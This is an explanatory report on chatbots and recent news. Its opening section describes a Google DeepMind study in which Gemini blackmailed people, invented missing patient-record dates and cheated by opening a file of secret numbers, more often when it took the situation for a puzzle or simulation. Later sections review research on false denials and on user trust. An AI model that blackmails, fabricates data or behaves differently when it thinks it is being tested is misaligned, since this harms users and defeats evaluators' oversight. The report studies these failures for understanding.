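### When a model thinks the test is a game

All these tests rely on the assumption that the model takes the situation seriously. Researchers often worry that a model will behave better than usual when it recognises a test, which would make it look safer than it is. In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, when Gemini's reasoning clearly treated the situation as contrived, the model behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

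The team used three sets of tests. In the largest, with 400 runs, the model's task conflicts with ethical considerations. For example, a clinic needs complete patient records to pass an audit, but the model finds that some data is missing. In the second set, the model has to guess a secret number from unreliable hints and can cheat by opening the file that contains it. The third is the blackmail scenario at a fictional company. Another model classified Gemini's full reasoning by how it interpreted the situation.

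| What Gemini took the situation for | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or attempted jailbreak | Fewer |
| A safety or ethics test | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play without consequences | More |

Gemini sometimes reasoned that blackmail was the intended solution to the puzzle. In another run it considered whether to "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in all these settings, so the scenarios don't force a model to misbehave.

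The result is a correlation, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim that seeing a puzzle caused the bad behaviour, though it considers this plausible. Relatively few of the examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro fell into the simulation category, the one most relevant to news. The judge was also a Gemini model, but GPT-5.4 gave similar results on a sample.

If a chatbot believes that nothing is real, it is also harder to decide whether it is lying. On the traditional account, a liar must address someone he believes to be a person. If Gemini believes that no real user exists, an invented date might not be a lie, even though a real user reads it and believes it. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each statement with the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant, whatever role it is playing. They argue that the harm is the same either way, because the user sees the same falsehood.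 Their rule seems better for a chatbot that answers questions about the news.

The larger problem arises if Gemini treats real events as simulated, as its date confusion suggests it sometimes does. If a date in 2026 is enough to make it treat a situation as a simulation, then behavior that might be excused in a simulation, such as the invented dates and the blackmail, could also occur with real users. A model that fills gaps in imaginary patient records might also fill gaps in real ones, or in a summary of this week's news. jefftk saw a mild sign of this when Gemini treated his question about the news as a request for a forecast.

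Models that treat real events as simulated also make it harder to tell whether a test is realistic. Researchers can count how often a model's reasoning mentions a simulation during a test, but Gemini sometimes mentions one when discussing real news. They would need to compare that rate with the rate in ordinary conversations.

Google DeepMind's study of unethical behaviour didn't measure date confusion, so it can't show whether that confusion leads to unethical behaviour. A simple test would give Gemini the same incomplete report twice, once with dates from 2023 and once with dates from 2026, and count how many of the missing figures it invents each time. If it invents more in the 2026 version, and mostly when its reasoning mentions a simulation, the confusion is affecting its behaviour as well as its reasoning.

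## What these answers do to users' trust

When a chatbot falsely denies that an event happened, users who know it did may stop trusting the chatbot, while users who don't know may start to doubt true news reports. Other people may then cite the denial as evidence that the event is in question. Experiments have measured parts of the first two effects, but the only evidence for the third is a few published examples.

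### Users who know the facts

Abe Gurko had used ChatGPT for two years before it argued with him, denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. Until then, Gurko says, it had always corrected itself when it was wrong. This time it told him to check his sources. It eventually conceded, but by then he no longer trusted it "in that quiet, automatic way". He then showed ChatGPT an edited version of his article about the argument, and it again denied that Mamdani was mayor and told him he couldn't publish the piece.

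ChatGPT's arguing seems to have damaged Gurko's trust more than its original mistake did, since he says he expects a chatbot to be wrong sometimes. He still plans to use ChatGPT but will check some things with Claude. In That Howling Infinite's writer, who read Gurko's post the day after his own argument about Maduro, also turned to Claude and still calls chatbots "useful and uber efficient".

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Both writers lost some trust in ChatGPT but kept using chatbots.

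Published complaints like theirs may not be typical. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) classified users' comments on several kinds of chatbot error. For factual errors, 9 per cent expressed distrust, 12 per cent made their trust depend on how the AI performed in future, and 18 per cent thought the error was minor. For hallucinations, 18 per cent expressed distrust and 20 per cent made their trust depend on future performance. But the study was about chatbots that apologise, and Gurko complained mainly that ChatGPT wouldn't apologise.

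### Users who don't know the facts

The Tow Center argued in CJR that Perplexity's answer about Maduro was not only outdated but also implied that someone had misled the user, because it attributed the reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The Tow Center wrote that such answers "risk persuading users that they have been manipulated". It also objected to WIRED's advice to remember that chatbots' knowledge may be out of date, because users can't see how Perplexity routes their questions. The advice also does little to help someone who doesn't know that anything has changed.

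ChatGPT went further in its argument with the blogger behind In That Howling Infinite. When he listed CNN, NPR and other sources, it suggested that he might have seen vandalised Wikipedia pages, fabricated screenshots or convincing fake articles. He knew the reports were real, but someone who had only heard a rumour of the capture might have come away distrusting the sources that could have confirmed it.

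The Tow Center didn't test whether users believe such answers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw a fact-check of each headline by ChatGPT 3.5, which wrongly judged four of the 20 true headlines to be false. Belief in those four was 12.75 percentage points lower among participants who had to view the fact-checks than among those who saw none. The standardised effect (*d*, the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores) was −0.38, which in size falls between the conventional benchmarks for small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

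ChatGPT was unsure about another 13 of the true headlines, often replying that it had no information on whether the event had happened. DeVerna and colleagues report no significant change in belief in these headlines. So when the news was true, admitting ignorance did less harm than a denial. But ChatGPT was also unsure about two false headlines, and its uncertainty raised belief in them by 9.12 points (*d* = 0.22). This result comes from only two headlines, but it suggests that answering "I can't tell" can make a false story more credible.

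A newer model with web search had a similar influence. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans discussed headlines with chatbots built on GPT-5.1 and rated their trust in each headline before and after. Even wrong or inconclusive verdicts from the chatbots significantly changed that trust. Earlier researchers called one form of this the "tainted truth" effect, in which a mistaken warning makes people trust accurate news less.

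### Whether users notice that a chatbot is unreliable

Gurko could tell that ChatGPT was wrong because he already knew who the mayor was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people don't already know the answer. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the four experiments, the adviser was an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the AI model persuaded participants.

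| | Assistant with an accurate record | Assistant with an inaccurate record |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

When participants didn't have the correct answers, they didn't learn to trust the accurate assistant more. Even when they had them, many were slow to become suspicious. In the first experiment, with 123 students, one group's assistant was wrong in each of the first four conversations, and the students found this out every time. It still persuaded 61 per cent of them in the fifth, about a question they had been unsure of.

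The students in that group realised that the assistant was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. As explanations, they rated honest error at 5.7 on a seven-point scale and an instruction to mislead them at 5.9. The assistant had in fact been instructed to mislead them. ChatGPT's denials about Maduro and Mamdani look like honest errors, yet both writers accused it of gaslighting. Users seem to be bad at telling whether a chatbot is mistaken or deceptive, and a long argument with it probably makes them more likely to suspect deception.

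These results may overstate the danger for major news. Someone who asks about Maduro on the morning of the raid will probably learn the truth from television by the evening and realize the chatbot was wrong, but someone who gets an outdated answer about a voting rule may never find out.

### Denials that other people repeat

Miller published a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly denied that Charlie Kirk had been killed. The headline refers to Kirk's "death (if any)", although Miller tells ChatGPT in the conversation that "there WAS a shooting". The phrase may be a joke at ChatGPT's expense, but the headline also says that the circumstances are "so confusing that ChatGPT can't handle it". This treats the chatbot's failure as a sign that something is odd about Kirk's death, when old training data is a more likely cause. Someone who reads only the headline could easily take the denial as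 a reason to doubt that Kirk is dead.

Two obscure web pages made a different mistake about the Maduro raid, treating it as something WIRED had made up for its test of chatbots. Irshad's (2026) blog post *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News*, dated the day after the raid, calls the capture a "fictional event" and ChatGPT's denial "factually correct". It says Gemini confirmed a "hypothetical attack", although Gemini's answer was right. The post also warns readers about confident errors by AI. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* claims that WIRED used a "fabricated scenario" to see how chatbots handle false information.

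Both pages are useful only as examples of the error. Neither is a reliable source on the raid or WIRED's test, and neither shows how the error arose. The writers may have believed the denials that WIRED quoted, or found the raid too improbable to be real. Irshad also describes late 2025 as "a future date" in a post from January 2026, which resembles Gemini's date confusion. But Irshad signed the post, and nothing shows that a model wrote it.

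Pages like these could mislead chatbots as well as people. A chatbot that searched for the raid might find one of them and treat it as independent support for its own denial. There is no evidence that this has happened, and far more pages report the capture correctly.

News outlets mostly repeated the denials of Kirk's death to correct them. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists a dozen articles from 11 and 12 September 2025, with headlines about false fact-checks and AI misinformation. The page's AI-generated summary gives no measurements to support its claim that the chatbots fuelled conspiracy theories.

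### Refusals and expressions of doubt

If chatbots should admit ignorance instead of denying events, users' reactions to the admission matter. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans rate 18 answers each, some correct and some false. Most participants also saw two or four refusals. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but still found them more satisfying than refusals. On average, definite answers scored about 1.9 points higher for satisfaction than refusals on a five-point scale. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on ratings like these may learn to guess.

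When refusals were rare, explaining that the AI had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. The increase was small and not statistically significant when refusals were more frequent.

The refusals didn't significantly change participants' overall rating of the system, which included its trustworthiness. This is encouraging for developers who want a more cautious chatbot. But the refusals didn't make its other answers seem more accurate either. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that never refused, by 0.41 points. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they are the users a confident denial is most likely to mislead.

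The evidence on milder expressions of doubt is mixed. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model's answers and less reliant on them. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and accuracy. These findings are compatible, because a person may rely less on an uncertain answer and still trust a system more when its expressions of doubt prove reliable.

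The way a chatbot shows uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relationships an answer describes led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the AI's estimate of its own reliability as a substitute for checking.

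### Fiction labels

No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when a chatbot calls real news fictional, simulated or hypothetical. The studies by DeVerna and He measured the effect of calling true news false, which is close to a flat denial.

The nearest comparison may be research on labels that mark text as AI-generated. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed a representative sample of British adults an article, labeled as AI-generated for half of them. The label made the article seem less accurate but had few wider effects. Some earlier studies had found no effect on credibility. In these experiments researchers applied the label, whereas ChatGPT applied its own to the BBC article about Maduro during an argument. Calling an event simulated also means that it didn't happen, whereas an article labeled as AI-generated can still be true.

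A fiction label could do more damage than a flat denial because it gives the user a reason to dismiss any later report as another fake. It could also do less, because the claim that the BBC is part of a simulation sounds absurd. An experiment could test this by showing people the same true report with a flat denial, a fiction label, an admission of ignorance or no comment. It should separately measure their belief in the event, their trust in the news outlet and their trust in the chatbot.

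### How many people use chatbots for news

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source. The University of Oxford says the figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

In the survey, 20 per cent of respondents trusted news from chatbots, while 37 per cent trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44 per cent among chatbot users and 17 per cent among everyone else. Good experiences may have increased users' trust, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to use them. Anyone who stopped using chatbots because of a false denial would now count as a non-user. The survey therefore can't show how such answers affect trust.

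A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable. A false denial could especially harm these people, because they use the chatbot to help decide which reports to believe.

Roughly four in ten people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source (4 per cent of all respondents across 27 markets, where 9 per cent used chatbots for news). Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news. But people may overstate how often they check, and a chatbot that denies an event without searching may give them no source to click on.

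### Whether lower trust is healthy

Some loss of trust would be welcome, because chatbots make mistakes about the news and people who check the answers are better off. But it matters whether users become more careful only with the answers that are likely to be wrong or with all of them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions, ten of them about recent changes, and it gets five of those ten and two of the other 90 wrong. If he checks only the ten recent ones, he catches five of the seven errors. To catch the other two, he would have to check 90 more answers, and he would probably give up.

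Gurko seems closer to general distrust, since he wonders whether "every fact" will now need a second source. One of his readers suggested a narrower remedy, telling ChatGPT to search for the latest information. Another reported that ChatGPT first named the same wrong mayor but corrected itself when told to search. Searching is more useful than asking Claude from memory, because a second chatbot's knowledge may also be outdated.

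Jones and colleagues provide some evidence that people can be selective about which answers they believe. In their first experiment, one assistant was right in half of the early conversations, making it more like a real chatbot than one that is always wrong. In the final conversation it persuaded 71 per cent of students when its answer was false and, judging from the published totals, about 87 per cent when it was true. The difference is in the right direction, but it comes from only 44 students. Across the experiments, true claims had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers, which people who ask a chatbot what happened this morning usually are not.

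Trust can also fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small experiment with 83 participants, chatbots that opposed the user's view got an average trust score of 4.56, compared with 5.49 for balanced ones. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that people trusted AI less after a chatbot from their own political side disagreed with them. A chatbot that correctly tells users that a rumour they believe is false may therefore lose their trust as well.

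A reputation for political bias has a smaller effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a strong warning that the chatbot was biased slightly lowered general trust in chatbots (*d* = −0.10). It lowered people's willingness to let AI challenge their views again by a larger amount (*d* = −0.20). None of these experiments tested whether a refusal makes a chatbot look biased, and Nahar and colleagues left out political questions. It is therefore unknown how much trust Google lost when AI Mode wouldn't name the winner of the 2020 election.

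Users could more easily decide which answers to trust if a chatbot clearly showed whether it had searched before answering. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers. It also cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer, so users would still need to open the links.
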